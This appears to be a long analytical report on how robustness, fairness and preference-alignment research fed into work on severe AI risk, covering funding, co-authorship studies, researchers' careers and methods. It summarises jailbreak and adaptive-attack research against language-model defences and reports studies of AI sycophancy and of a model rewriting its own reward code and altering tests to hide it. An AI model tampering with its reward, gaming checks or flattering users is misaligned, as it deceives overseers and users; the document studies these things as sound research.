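### Who paid for the safety papers

The same project searched the first pages and acknowledgments of the safety papers for the names of listed safety organizations, training programmes and funders, and a language model then checked each match. About 600 of about 2,300 papers had a confirmed connection to at least one of them. The share was 56% in 2019 (5 of 9 papers) and 16% in 2026 (150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available).

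Nine papers are far too few to start a trend from, so this doesn't reliably show that outsiders are taking over the field. A single paper changes the 2019 figure by 11 percentage points. If the classifier had counted nine more papers as safety, perhaps some of the missing work on adversarial examples, and none of them had a connection, the share would have been 28%.

The years 2019 to 2025 give a better comparison. Subtracting the 2026 papers from the totals leaves roughly 450 connected papers out of 1,350, or about a third. The share in 2026 was half that. The fall in share seems real, even though the number of connected papers kept growing. It may be somewhat exaggerated, because the search used a fixed list of organizations and would have missed any new ones not on it. The project's creators estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations.

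Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports much AI safety work, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, more than any other funder. The Long-Term Future Fund follows with ten and the Future of Life Institute with eight. The project also assigned each paper to the one organization that led it. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, led the most papers, with 48, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Companies rank highest if papers with any affiliated author are counted, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

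This pattern fits absorption, since most safety papers at these conferences now come from people with no visible tie to the organizations that promoted the subject. But acknowledgments are less informative than the grant records Fujimura had for cancer research. They don't give the size of a grant or show whether the money changed what a researcher chose to study. A doctoral student who took up AI safety after a summer programme may also have stopped acknowledging the programme three papers later.

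### Co-authors in safety and ethics

Fairness and safety researchers might still work together, even if ideas from fairness research rarely carry a safety label. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested this with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers containing at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords. In a trial, these keywords wrongly accepted 41% of unrelated papers as safety and 56% as ethics, so they used a language model to make a second selection, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

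Roytburg and Miller labeled each paper by its keywords. Of the papers, 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords, and 609 had both. They gave each author a score that combined the labels of that author's papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, linking those who had written a paper together.

Their main result is that 83.1% of co-author links join two people in the same community, a measure of homophily (the tendency to associate with people like oneself). Their figures imply that about 47 of every 100 links join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 cross between the groups. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the links would still have joined people in the same group.

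Roytburg and Miller used two null models, or randomized versions of the network, to test whether chance could explain the homophily they found. In the first, they kept every link and shuffled the labels among the authors. In the second, they kept each author's number of links but changed whom each author was linked to. Homophily as high as 83.1% was very unlikely in either model.

Neither null model corrects for a bias in how authors were labelled. A jointly written safety paper pushes each of its authors towards the safety label, so co-authors would tend to match even if nobody preferred to work within their own field. Randomizing the network removes this effect from the comparison but not from the real data. A stricter test would shuffle the papers' labels and then work out the authors' labels again. Some separation would probably remain, but 83.1% is too high a measure of how far researchers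 avoid the other field.

By the same reasoning, the 17 crossing links must involve people with mixed records whom the calculation placed on one side. An author with only safety papers cannot have written with an author who has only ethics papers, because their joint paper would count for both. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328 (51%) had used keywords from both lists, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two isolated communities.

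Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but in their detailed results this figure is for authors. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of these chains, but the figure was still 86.4% after they shuffled the safety and ethics labels. A few people with very many co-authors will link any two groups in such a network, so almost none of this concentration is specific to safety and ethics.

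Co-authorship distances suggest a mild separation between the safety and ethics communities. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs in which both people work on ethics. At seven steps, the gap between the communities is no longer statistically significant.

These results also depend on the keyword lists. The safety list includes "human feedback", "explainability", "AI robustness" and "testing", and the ethics list includes "transparency", "misinformation" and "copyright". A paper on a new variant of DPO could count as safety because it mentions human feedback, even if its writers never considered loss of control. A fairness researcher who explains loan decisions could count as partly a safety researcher. The network therefore gives little direct evidence about contact between the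 fairness wave and people who study severe risks.

Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because they considered it the clearest sign of active collaboration. They acknowledge that it leaves out influence through reading. Someone could learn how to audit a product from a fairness paper and then use the method on a dangerous model without meeting the people who wrote the paper.

### How the definition sets the total

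The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counted far more safety research than any of these studies. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023. ETO identified them with a model trained on a "very broad definition" of safety research, and warns that the model sometimes includes articles it shouldn't. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, listed algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning among the notable clusters of safety research.

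Toner and Acharya (2022) made a narrower count in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looking for groups of related papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they found eight such groups with a little over 15,000 papers, out of more than 1.9 million on AI.

| Count | Research it treats as AI safety | Where fairness goes | Total |
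|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Anything commonly linked to safety or security | Inside safety | About 45,000 articles, 2018–2023 |
| Toner and Acharya | Robustness, interpretability, reward learning | Not one of the three areas | Just over 15,000 papers |
| Roytburg and Miller | Papers with safety keywords only | The opposite community | 2,874 papers, 2020–2025 |
| 2026 classification | Advanced models and misalignment | A separate class | 2,328 papers, 2019–2026 |

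The share of the fairness wave that became safety research therefore ranges from all of it under ETO's definition to none of it under the 2026 classification. Both results follow from the definitions alone, without any examination of what the researchers were doing.

The difference in size reflects coverage as well as definitions. ETO searched hundreds of millions of articles, whereas the 2026 classification covered three selective conferences. The classification included 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, about 0.9% of those accepted, while ETO put safety at about 2% of all AI research for nearly the same years. The totals therefore differ by a factor of about 200 and the shares by a factor of about two.

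The definition has a larger effect on apparent growth. ETO's count roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, while the conference count rose elevenfold between 2019 and 2023. A broad definition includes robustness and fairness papers that already existed in large numbers, so its count starts higher and grows proportionally much more slowly than a count centred on advanced models, which starts close to zero. As a result, credible figures can support either the claim that safety research is booming or the claim that it is neglected.

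ETO also found that safety articles had an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. This average is a weak measure of influence because ETO's definition of safety includes some of the most popular topics in machine learning, whose papers mostly cite one another. A citation from another paper on image attacks counts the same as one from a team trying to stop an agent from escaping its test environment.

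## Case histories of people, methods and practices that moved into risk-focused work

Individual histories are better evidence of a research wave's influence than citations, because researchers explain why they change jobs and companies sometimes say where they got an idea. A citation doesn't show whether the person citing a paper would have worked differently without it. A case counts as feedback only if the same thing probably wouldn't have happened without the research wave. A few cases can prove that people or methods moved, but not how many.

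### Robustness researchers in risk-related posts

Nicholas Carlini, known for breaking defences against adversarial examples, announced in March 2025 that he was leaving Google DeepMind to spend a year at Anthropic. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) described the job as a continuation of his research on adversarial machine learning and complained that DeepMind's leaders had made it hard to publish work on security flaws. He had also considered starting a security non-profit or applying for a university post, but thought he could have the most impact at a company that trains large models, where he might influence their design before release. He did not expect full artificial general intelligence within two or three years, though he said he was very uncertain.

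Fear of an imminent catastrophe therefore doesn't explain Carlini's move. According to a June 2026 profile in the Hindustan Times, *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*, he thought in 2019 that OpenAI was "unreasonable" to suggest that GPT-2 might be too dangerous to release. In March 2026 he showed security researchers how he had used Anthropic's AI to find and exploit a bug in Linux. He had never found a Linux bug before. Two days later he wrote to colleagues, "I don't think we should release Mythos yet," referring to the company's new model.

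He was alarmed by how well the model could hack, a skill that has little to do with altered photographs. He had also written about cryptography in high school, so he would probably have gone into computer security anyway. But the wave brought him into machine learning years before AI companies needed people with his skills, and it gave him a reputation that made colleagues listen. He is now a mentor at MATS, the training programme for safety researchers.

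Dan Hendrycks is a clearer example of someone who cared about AI risk first. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he recalled that he wrote his first paper, in 2016, about a component of neural networks to prove that he could do ordinary research "before I get into the safety stuff." He then worked mostly on images because researchers at the time judged progress in deep learning mainly by image tasks. His second most cited paper, from 2019, tests how well classifiers work on degraded images.

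Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) after his doctorate. TIME reported that in May 2023 CAIS published a short statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hendrycks was already concerned about AI risk when the robustness wave gave him a subject that conferences would accept. Without the wave, he would probably have reached much the same position through another topic.

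He also drew others into risk-focused work. CAIS's *AI Safety Research* lists *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda he wrote with Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. The agenda names robustness as one of four problems ready for research. Schulman and Steinhardt had both co-written *Concrete Problems*, so Carlini was already working with people interested in AI risk four years before he joined Anthropic.

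Aleksander Mądry, who had put adversarial training into its standard mathematical form, became the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023. The team's job was to forecast and guard against catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that copy themselves. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum, he said he wanted to move discussion of such risks "beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements and data-driven predictions". This resembles his complaint in 2017 that defences lacked a precise guarantee. But the statement doesn't mention adversarial examples, and many scientists with no background in robustness would have written the same sentence.

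He stayed only briefly before OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Anyone counting appointments in 2023 would have recorded him as a permanent gain for risk-focused work.

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had developed classifiers mathematically proven to resist small changes to their inputs. When he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, the company gave his work on "the robustness of machine learning classifiers" as a reason for the appointment, along with his work on safety and alignment (OpenAI, 2024). He chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, whose oversight became part of the agreements under which California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025.

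In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the committee could request delays to a release "until certain mitigations are met", but would not say whether it ever had. One of his worries was that an agent might read malicious text on the internet and leak private data, which is close to an adversarial example. Others, such as bioweapons and users' mental health, are far from his earlier research. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy non-profit Encode and a critic of OpenAI, thought Kolter a good choice but warned that the company's commitments might be just words.

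Kolter knew OpenAI's founders well enough to attend its launch party in 2015, so personal contacts may have helped him get the post. But he probably would not have qualified for it without the robustness wave, and no source suggests that he entered the field because of extreme risks.

Most researchers changed subject without changing employer. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole field shifting towards general-purpose language models. That shift brings the field's researchers closer to the systems that risk researchers worry about. A prompt that makes a chatbot swear and one that makes it help with a weapon can raise the same technical question, and a researcher may study both without having an opinion about catastrophic risk.

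### Methods from image classifiers on language models

Some risk-focused researchers deliberately borrowed from the adversarial examples wave. Paul Christiano's 2018 essay on how to stop an AI system from ever failing disastrously discussed three techniques, two of which, adversarial training and formal verification, were already established in robustness research.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, tried adversarial training in 2022. The lead researcher was Daniel Ziegler, who had led OpenAI's early work on training GPT-2 from human choices. The team had a language model continue short stories and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Injuries represented catastrophes, and the aim was a system that would never let an injury through. Contractors used a tool that suggested changes to help them find passages that fooled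 the classifier, and the team trained the classifier on those passages.

Training the classifier on its own failures roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to fool it, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Quality on ordinary stories did not suffer. But a patient person could still fool the classifier in under an hour, and the team later wrote that it had fallen well short of its goal. The team had taken the training method from earlier research on adversarial images, where the results had also been disappointing.

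Attack methods carried over to language models more successfully. In 2023 Andy Zou, Carlini, Kolter and colleagues showed that an automated search could find text that made chatbots ignore their safety training. The search used gradients, as attacks on images had, and text that worked on freely available models often worked on commercial ones too. The same year, Carlini and others found that language models that accept images were easy to attack through the image, using existing methods with little adaptation.

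*Scaling Trends* (2024), a study of robustness in language models of different sizes, traces its subject back to Szegedy's work on image classifiers but describes many of the newer weaknesses as qualitatively different. People find some of these weaknesses just by talking to a model, and would have found them without any research on images.

Defenders also needed new ideas, and in 2024 Hendrycks, Kolter and colleagues developed "circuit breakers". Developers collect text on a dangerous subject, record the patterns of activity it produces inside the model, and train the model to scramble those patterns while behaving as before on ordinary text. If the model then starts to write about the dangerous subject, it produces nonsense.

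Hendrycks explained in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution that a chatbot under attack only has to stop, which is easier than the classic robustness problem of getting an image classifier to give the right answer. He said that image robustness had "looked almost hopeless", with gains of perhaps one or two percentage points a year, but he was more optimistic about language models. In a contest then under way, several hundred people had attacked 25 models. After about three days and perhaps 20,000 attempts, nobody had broken the three with circuit breakers. He added that somebody might do so the next day, and that the rules allowed only a single message rather than a long conversation.

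His caution proved justified in October 2025, when Milad Nasr, Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues tested twelve published defences for language models, including circuit breakers, with attacks adapted to each. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Carlini and Tramèr had done the same with image defences in 2020, and now worked with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In moving to language models, they clearly brought with them the practice of testing a defence against someone who knows how it works.

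Companies also place classifiers around a model to block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic described one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, in early 2025. The company wrote down which content was allowed and which was not, used a language model to generate many examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to try to bypass the system, and four people got through all eight levels of the challenge.

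Research on adversarial examples contributed little to the practice of filtering with classifiers, which email providers were already doing in the 1990s. It is more likely the source of the expectation that a filter must withstand weeks of paid attacks before anyone trusts it, though computer security had bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) long before.

Red-teaming has a similar history. Armies and computer security firms used the term for staged attacks on their own side decades before research on adversarial images began. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes a standing group that tests what the company's models can do in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. The group often tests how dangerous a model could be if misused, rather than whether someone can fool it. Such teams would exist without robustness researchers, though these researchers fit easily into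 them.

### Does robustness matter to alignment?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the non-profit FAR.AI, argues that weaknesses to adversarial attack threaten most plans for aligning advanced AI. In these plans, developers use other models to train or check a main system, such as the reward model in RLHF. Training pushes the main system towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes, so the main system is in effect an attacker, even if it has no intention to deceive. On this view, reward over-optimization, which OpenAI's researchers measured in 2022, is an adversarial attack on the reward model.

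FAR.AI rates the risk high for RLHF and for debate between AI systems, because a helper system's judgments directly determine what the main system learns. It rates the risk low to medium for a system that only imitates human examples, since its training doesn't reward fooling anyone, but such a system would also stop improving at about human level. Tools that inspect a model without training it get the same rating, although a developer who keeps adjusting the model until the tool reports no problem is training against the tool.

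FAR.AI tested whether more capable AI systems are harder to fool by attacking KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. The researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo itself, and it beat a superhuman version 97% of the time. Go should have been a hard case for the attacker, because Go programs learn by trying to beat opponents and their designers have every reason to make them robust. FAR.AI acknowledges that the result may not carry over to systems with broader abilities.

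FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. "Solved" meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. The last two guesses add up to an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives before robustness is solved.

Some alignment researchers are much more critical of the adversarial examples wave. They remember many conference posters presenting work on tiny pixel changes as helpful for AI safety, and they think those claims were mostly wrong. They object that adversarial training removes the errors a developer can see and leaves the ones nobody has noticed. It also makes models more useful, so it may speed up AI development as much as it makes AI safer. Protection against one sort of attack often fails against another.

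These objections apply to the wave's methods, and FAR.AI largely agrees with them. It notes that robustness had already received a lot of attention with modest progress, and would rather develop alignment methods that still work when the helper systems are exploitable. It mainly draws on the wave's finding that ten years of skilled effort did not produce a robust classifier. The failure of so many defences for thumbnail images is a good reason not to trust a reward model under optimisation pressure, even though another such defence may do nothing for alignment.

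Risk researchers might have reached that conclusion anyway. *Concrete Problems* described reward hacking in 2016, and economists have long known that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for raising it. But FAR.AI cites Szegedy's paper and Gilmer's, and without them it would have had far less evidence that the problem is hard to fix.

### From model cards to system cards

At the 2019 fairness conference now called FAccT, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and six other researchers proposed that developers publish a model card with every trained model. A model card is a document of one or two pages that states what the model is for, what it should not be used for, and how well it works for different groups of people. Their example card for a smile detector gave error rates by age and sex.

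OpenAI adopted model cards in 2019, crediting the paper by Mitchell and her colleagues as the inspiration for its GPT-2 card. It published a longer "system card" for DALL·E 2, an image generator, in 2022 and another for GPT-4 in 2023. For both, it credited model cards as an inspiration, along with the system cards that Meta had introduced to explain whole products instead of single models. Few other links between fairness research and work on severe risk are acknowledged so explicitly.

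Risk-focused researchers took over the format and used it for their own questions. GPT-4's system card covers weapons and cyberattacks as well as stereotypes. It reports that in an early test, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, found the model ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources without human help. Error rates by group, which were central to the original proposal, play only a small part in the card.

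Even without model cards, OpenAI would probably have published something about these dangers. It had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because of concerns about misuse, and in July 2023 it made voluntary safety commitments to the US government. Mądry listed system cards, red-teaming and work on bias among the ways OpenAI was meeting them. Fairness research supplied a ready-made type of document and the expectation that a release should come with one. A company still writes its own card and chooses most of the tests, so a long system card doesn't prove that a model is safe.

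### From algorithmic audits to audits of frontier models

In 2020, after the *Gender Shades* audits, Raji and colleagues proposed a procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems before release. They took much of it from aviation, medical devices and finance. In 2022, Raji and several co-authors set out what outside auditors would need, including access to the system and protection from retaliation by its owner.

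Researchers then extended auditing to language models. In 2023 Jakob Mökander and colleagues suggested three layers of audit, covering the company's procedures, the model itself and the products built on it. In 2024 Stephen Casper, who had led the critique of RLHF, and a large group of co-authors argued that auditors should be able to examine a model's inner workings, because they will miss serious problems if they can only type prompts. The paper brought together people from the fairness and safety communities. It appeared at FAccT and draws on earlier research on audits, so the connection is documented in this case.

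California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Hendrycks helped develop and promote the bill, according to The Cognitive Revolution. An account of a June 2025 policy conference, published by FAR.AI, describes New York's RAISE Act, then a bill, as requiring safety plans and third-party audits for companies developing frontier AI.

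Statutes rarely include the sources of their ideas. Public companies have had outside auditors for more than a century, so a lawmaker worried about AI could have copied that arrangement without hearing of *Gender Shades*. Fairness research plausibly influenced these proposals, but they can be explained without it. New York City's hiring law, under which few employers published audits, is still a useful warning. A frontier developer could also exploit discretion over whether a law applies to it.

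People and methods are harder to trace. Raji and Roel Dobbe responded directly to *Concrete Problems* by examining real accidents, and argued that its vocabulary left out the institutions around a model. Their response applies the argument of Selbst and colleagues to risk research. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who had published on fairness at the 2021 FAccT conference, later wrote about how small harms from AI might accumulate into an existential catastrophe. Researchers like these help explain why so many people in Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network had used keywords from both fields. Neither case shows that risk researchers changed their plans in response.

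Concept erasure, which removes a chosen piece of information from a model's internal representations, is the best candidate for a method that moved into risk-focused work. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues developed a version in 2020 so that classifiers could not use a person's sex. In 2023 he worked with Nora Belrose and others on an improved method, LEACE, intended for both fairness and interpretability. Researchers can use these methods to test whether a model relies on a particular concept, which matters for detecting dangerous behaviour but is only indirectly related to preventing a catastrophe.

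### Preference alignment and the debate over its effects

Paul Christiano was writing about the control of AI before he helped to invent RLHF, and he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (September 2026) reported that he was returning to join the board of the company's non-profit. The OpenAI Foundation, which mentioned his foundational work on RLHF, said he will serve on its safety committee under Kolter and be a non-voting observer on the company's own board. Kolter's seat is evidence that robustness research fed into work on severe risk, but Christiano's is not similar evidence for preference alignment, because he was already working on risk before RLHF.

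Whether RLHF helped risk-focused work at all is more contested. Christiano defended RLHF in a forum essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that researchers needed a basic method before they could work on harder problems, such as how to supervise an AI system on tasks that people cannot judge. They could hardly study these problems while models still failed at tasks that people can judge.

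He then answered the charge that RLHF had sped up dangerous progress by making AI more profitable. He thought the effect was small, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well for products, and because companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. Holding it back might also have hidden what models could do, making progress come later but more suddenly. He warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment, and did not defend every use of the method.

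Critics replied that this underestimated ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, was among those who thought RLHF had been important to the chatbot's commercial success. On this view, that success brought in money and competitors, which left safety researchers less time. RLHF was meant to make AI products safer, but its main effect would then have been to speed up their development.

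OpenAI's own results give the critics some support, since people preferred a small model trained with RLHF to the much larger GPT-3. But Christiano was comparing RLHF with training models only to imitate sample answers. In OpenAI's tests, models trained by imitation also beat the original GPT-3, though they did less well than models trained with RLHF. The experiments cannot show whether the public would have ignored a ChatGPT trained by imitation alone. RLHF probably brought forward a product that some company would have released before long. If so, the disagreement is about whether the extra months or years before its release would have been worth more than the research that RLHF made possible.

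In 2024 OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in code written by ChatGPT. In 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticisms to those written by people. CriticGPT is a modest example of the research Christiano had hoped for, in which a basic method helps people supervise work they would struggle to check alone. The method still relies on reviewers who can recognize a good criticism.

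Little of this debate concerns the academic wave, since most university papers on preference alignment came after ChatGPT and cannot have caused it. Academics contributed more clearly to what followed. Meta used DPO, a method invented by Stanford researchers, to train its Llama 3 models in 2024. That same year, David Wagner, one of the researchers who exposed obfuscated gradients, and several colleagues applied DPO to security, training models to ignore instructions hidden in a document. A later version of their defence was among the twelve that Nasr and colleagues attacked in 2025.

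The findings that came back to risk researchers are easier to credit. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found that five leading AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, so the training data encouraged sycophancy. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o had the same problem at a much larger scale.

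Carson Denison and colleagues, also mostly at Anthropic, asked in 2024 whether such habits could lead to more serious misbehavior. They trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat at, beginning with political flattery, and then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. It rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also altered tests that might have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials. The tasks were artificial and made cheating unusually easy, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary products, but the experiment connected a common chatbot fault to loss of control.

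Risk researchers had expected reward hacking since at least *Concrete Problems*, and in 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, warned that training on human approval might produce "sycophants". Widespread use of preference training let people observe and measure both problems. Most of the key experiments took place at companies whose safety teams had been interested from the start, so the academic wave may have made little difference to them.

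Of the three, professional practices are the least certain to have moved into risk-focused work. OpenAI said in 2024 that its public Model Spec would guide the people who create data for RLHF. Labelling instructions had previously been internal documents. Publishing them lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with its developer's intentions, which could help detect a model that works against its operators. However, legal and public pressure may explain the change as well as concern about such models does.

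In the table, "documented" means someone acknowledged the link or the same people brought the work into risk-focused research. "Plausible" means there was contact or a close resemblance, but other origins would also explain the case.

| Wave | People | Methods | Findings | Practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Documented: Carlini, Kolter and, briefly, Mądry. Hendrycks already cared about AI risk | Documented: adversarial training and automated attacks | Documented: FAR.AI's argument about exploitable helpers | Documented: attacks adapted to each defence. Plausible: red-teaming |
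| Fairness | Plausible: Raji and Kasirzadeh wrote on both subjects | Plausible: concept erasure | Plausible: Raji and Dobbe's response to *Concrete Problems* | Documented: system cards and research on audits. Plausible: audit laws |
| Preference alignment | Not found: the best-known figures worked on AI risk first | Documented: RLHF for CriticGPT, though risk researchers had helped to invent RLHF | Documented: sycophancy and reward hacking, both predicted earlier | Plausible: published rules for model behaviour |

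## What the pattern predicts and how such predictions have fared

Several researchers who watched the adversarial examples and fairness waves expect preference alignment to disappoint in a similar way. Their argument, set out in steps, is roughly this:

1. Researchers turned the worries about adversarial examples and discrimination into benchmark problems.
2. The benchmarks drew most of the research effort.
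3. Little of that effort reduced the harm people had worried about.
4. Preference alignment shares the features that caused this.
5. Preference alignment will therefore go the same way.

Two cases are very few to base a general rule on, and both are well known partly because they boomed. An analogy with them can still be good if the causes are clear and also present in the new case, so each step of the pattern needs checking.

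### How well the premises hold

Researchers did turn both worries into benchmark problems, although fairness never had a single agreed score. The comparison between fairness and alignment also predates the preference wave. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls an AI misaligned when the reward function it acts on differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. A lending model that ignores discrimination is misaligned by that definition, and the paper describes bias as fundamentally an alignment problem.

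Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the same comparison as a warning. He cites an early method for removing stereotypes from a computer's representations of words, which cut the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Somebody had to decide which link was a prejudice and which was part of a word's meaning.

The claim that most of the effort went into benchmarks is weaker. At most 42% of the fairness papers that Fabris and colleagues surveyed used Adult, COMPAS or German Credit. Many of the others probably ran similar experiments on different data, but fairness researchers also audited products and wrote documentation. Most early papers on defences against adversarial examples followed the standard rules, but those rules matter less now that so many papers are about language models.

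Some of the best evidence on harm comes from inside the field. Carlini (2024) wrote in a lecture abstract, *Making Adversarial ML Practical*, that a decade of research had had "little practical impact". The developers of the largest models did not use adversarial training against altered inputs, filter poisoned examples out of their training data, or use differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one record.

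This shows that companies did without the defences, but not that anyone was harmed as a result. Carlini's slides for an earlier talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), list three reasons to study the subject: general robustness, robustness to the worst possible attack, and robustness to practical attacks. Only the last is about harm that attackers are likely to do now, and the phishers in Apruzzese and colleagues' study needed only to blur logos. But the clearest fall in error rates followed the *Gender Shades* audit, which used a simple metric and no new algorithm. The premise about harm therefore fits the papers that competed on benchmarks much better than it fits the two waves as a whole.

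Preference alignment shares some of the features that caused trouble, including a score that hides a contested judgement. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that written principles inevitably conflict or give no answer, so whoever labels the data has to decide. If a user asks how to pick a lock, "be helpful" and "avoid harm" may favour different answers. Labellers may decide arbitrarily, and the model may not learn to decide as they did.

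Another shared feature is that training puts a fallible reward model under pressure that FAR.AI calls adversarial in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024). Preference alignment therefore resembles the adversarial examples wave and also contains its unsolved problem.

The prediction that alignment will "go the same way" is ambiguous, because people mean different things by alignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings: that a system does its tasks reliably, that it doesn't worsen social problems, or that it doesn't pursue goals that would lead it to take control from people. These aims can conflict. Training a model to make things up less often helps with the first two, but someone worried about a takeover might object that it also makes a scheming system more competent.

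Jha and colleagues classify InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, under the meaning of alignment as reliable task performance. By that standard, preference alignment has largely succeeded, since it helped turn erratic text predictors into products that hundreds of millions of people use. The prediction of failure is much more plausible for the other two meanings of alignment, which win rates hardly measure.

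Großmann goes further and argues that even a fully aligned model would not be enough, because systems that behave well individually can still do damage together through competition or feedback between machines and institutions. Selbst and colleagues made a similar criticism of fairness metrics that cover only the model. Großmann's claim that alignment is unsolvable is less convincing. It relies partly on proofs that no general procedure can efficiently check every possible system, and he accepts that narrow guarantees may still be possible. Similar proofs apply to ordinary software, yet engineers still make some programs very reliable.

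### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

Carlini made this prediction in July 2024 in a short talk in Vienna, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He was speaking to alignment researchers and others at a workshop that had 129 participants, according to *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). He said he was probably among the people in the room who knew least about alignment, but that in ten years their field might look like his. He said researchers in his field had written over nine thousand papers on getting a computer to recognize a slightly altered image of a cat, which any five-year-old can do, and had made "very limited progress".

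He was most bothered that researchers had failed under favourable conditions. Attacks on images use the same gradients as training, so anyone who can train a model can also attack it. No comparable method exists for ordinary compiled programs, where people have to hunt for bugs one by one. Yet researchers kept publishing defences that failed against gradient attacks. He also showed the CIFAR-10 record. In 2020 it had seemed on course to reach about 90% by the time of his talk, but it had since levelled off.

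Alignment researchers lack these advantages. Nobody can write a formula that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even with such a formula, an automated search would need a score that changes gradually as the attack gets closer to working. Researchers use substitutes, such as the probability that an answer opens with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb", but a model can give the instructions without opening that way. Text also consists of separate units, so an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, as one can a pixel.

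Carlini therefore expected his field's history to repeat itself, "but worse", with papers claiming robustness and nobody knowing whether to believe them. He advised the audience to choose problems they could solve without also having to solve adversarial examples.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might, because an image classifier takes in about a million continuous numbers, whereas a prompt is perhaps a thousand words from a fixed vocabulary. But he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and he didn't think anyone could judge a language model's defence that quickly.

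Fifteen months later he and his colleagues bypassed most of the twelve language-model defences they tested. He was right that such papers would claim too much, though he helped to produce the evidence for this himself. His fear that nobody could check them was partly wrong, because a good attack can show that a defence fails. Confirming that a defence works is harder, since attackers who fail may have missed something.

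### The same paper under two titles

Carlini also made the comparison in detail with Rando and two other researchers. They found that the new problems lacked almost everything that had made the image problem convenient.

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | A wrong label | A "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition |
| What the attacker may do | Change each pixel by at most 8/255 | Write any prompt and, in some studies, retrain the model |
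| How researchers find attacks | By following the gradient | Often by hand, because people did better than automated search |
| How they measure success | Accuracy on a test set | Usually another language model's verdict |
| What they test | A fixed model | Often a product that its owner keeps changing |

Using a language model as the judge can make the test circular. Suppose a developer builds a filter that blocks any answer the judge would label harmful. The filter then gets a perfect score by definition, even if the judge misses half of the dangerous answers.

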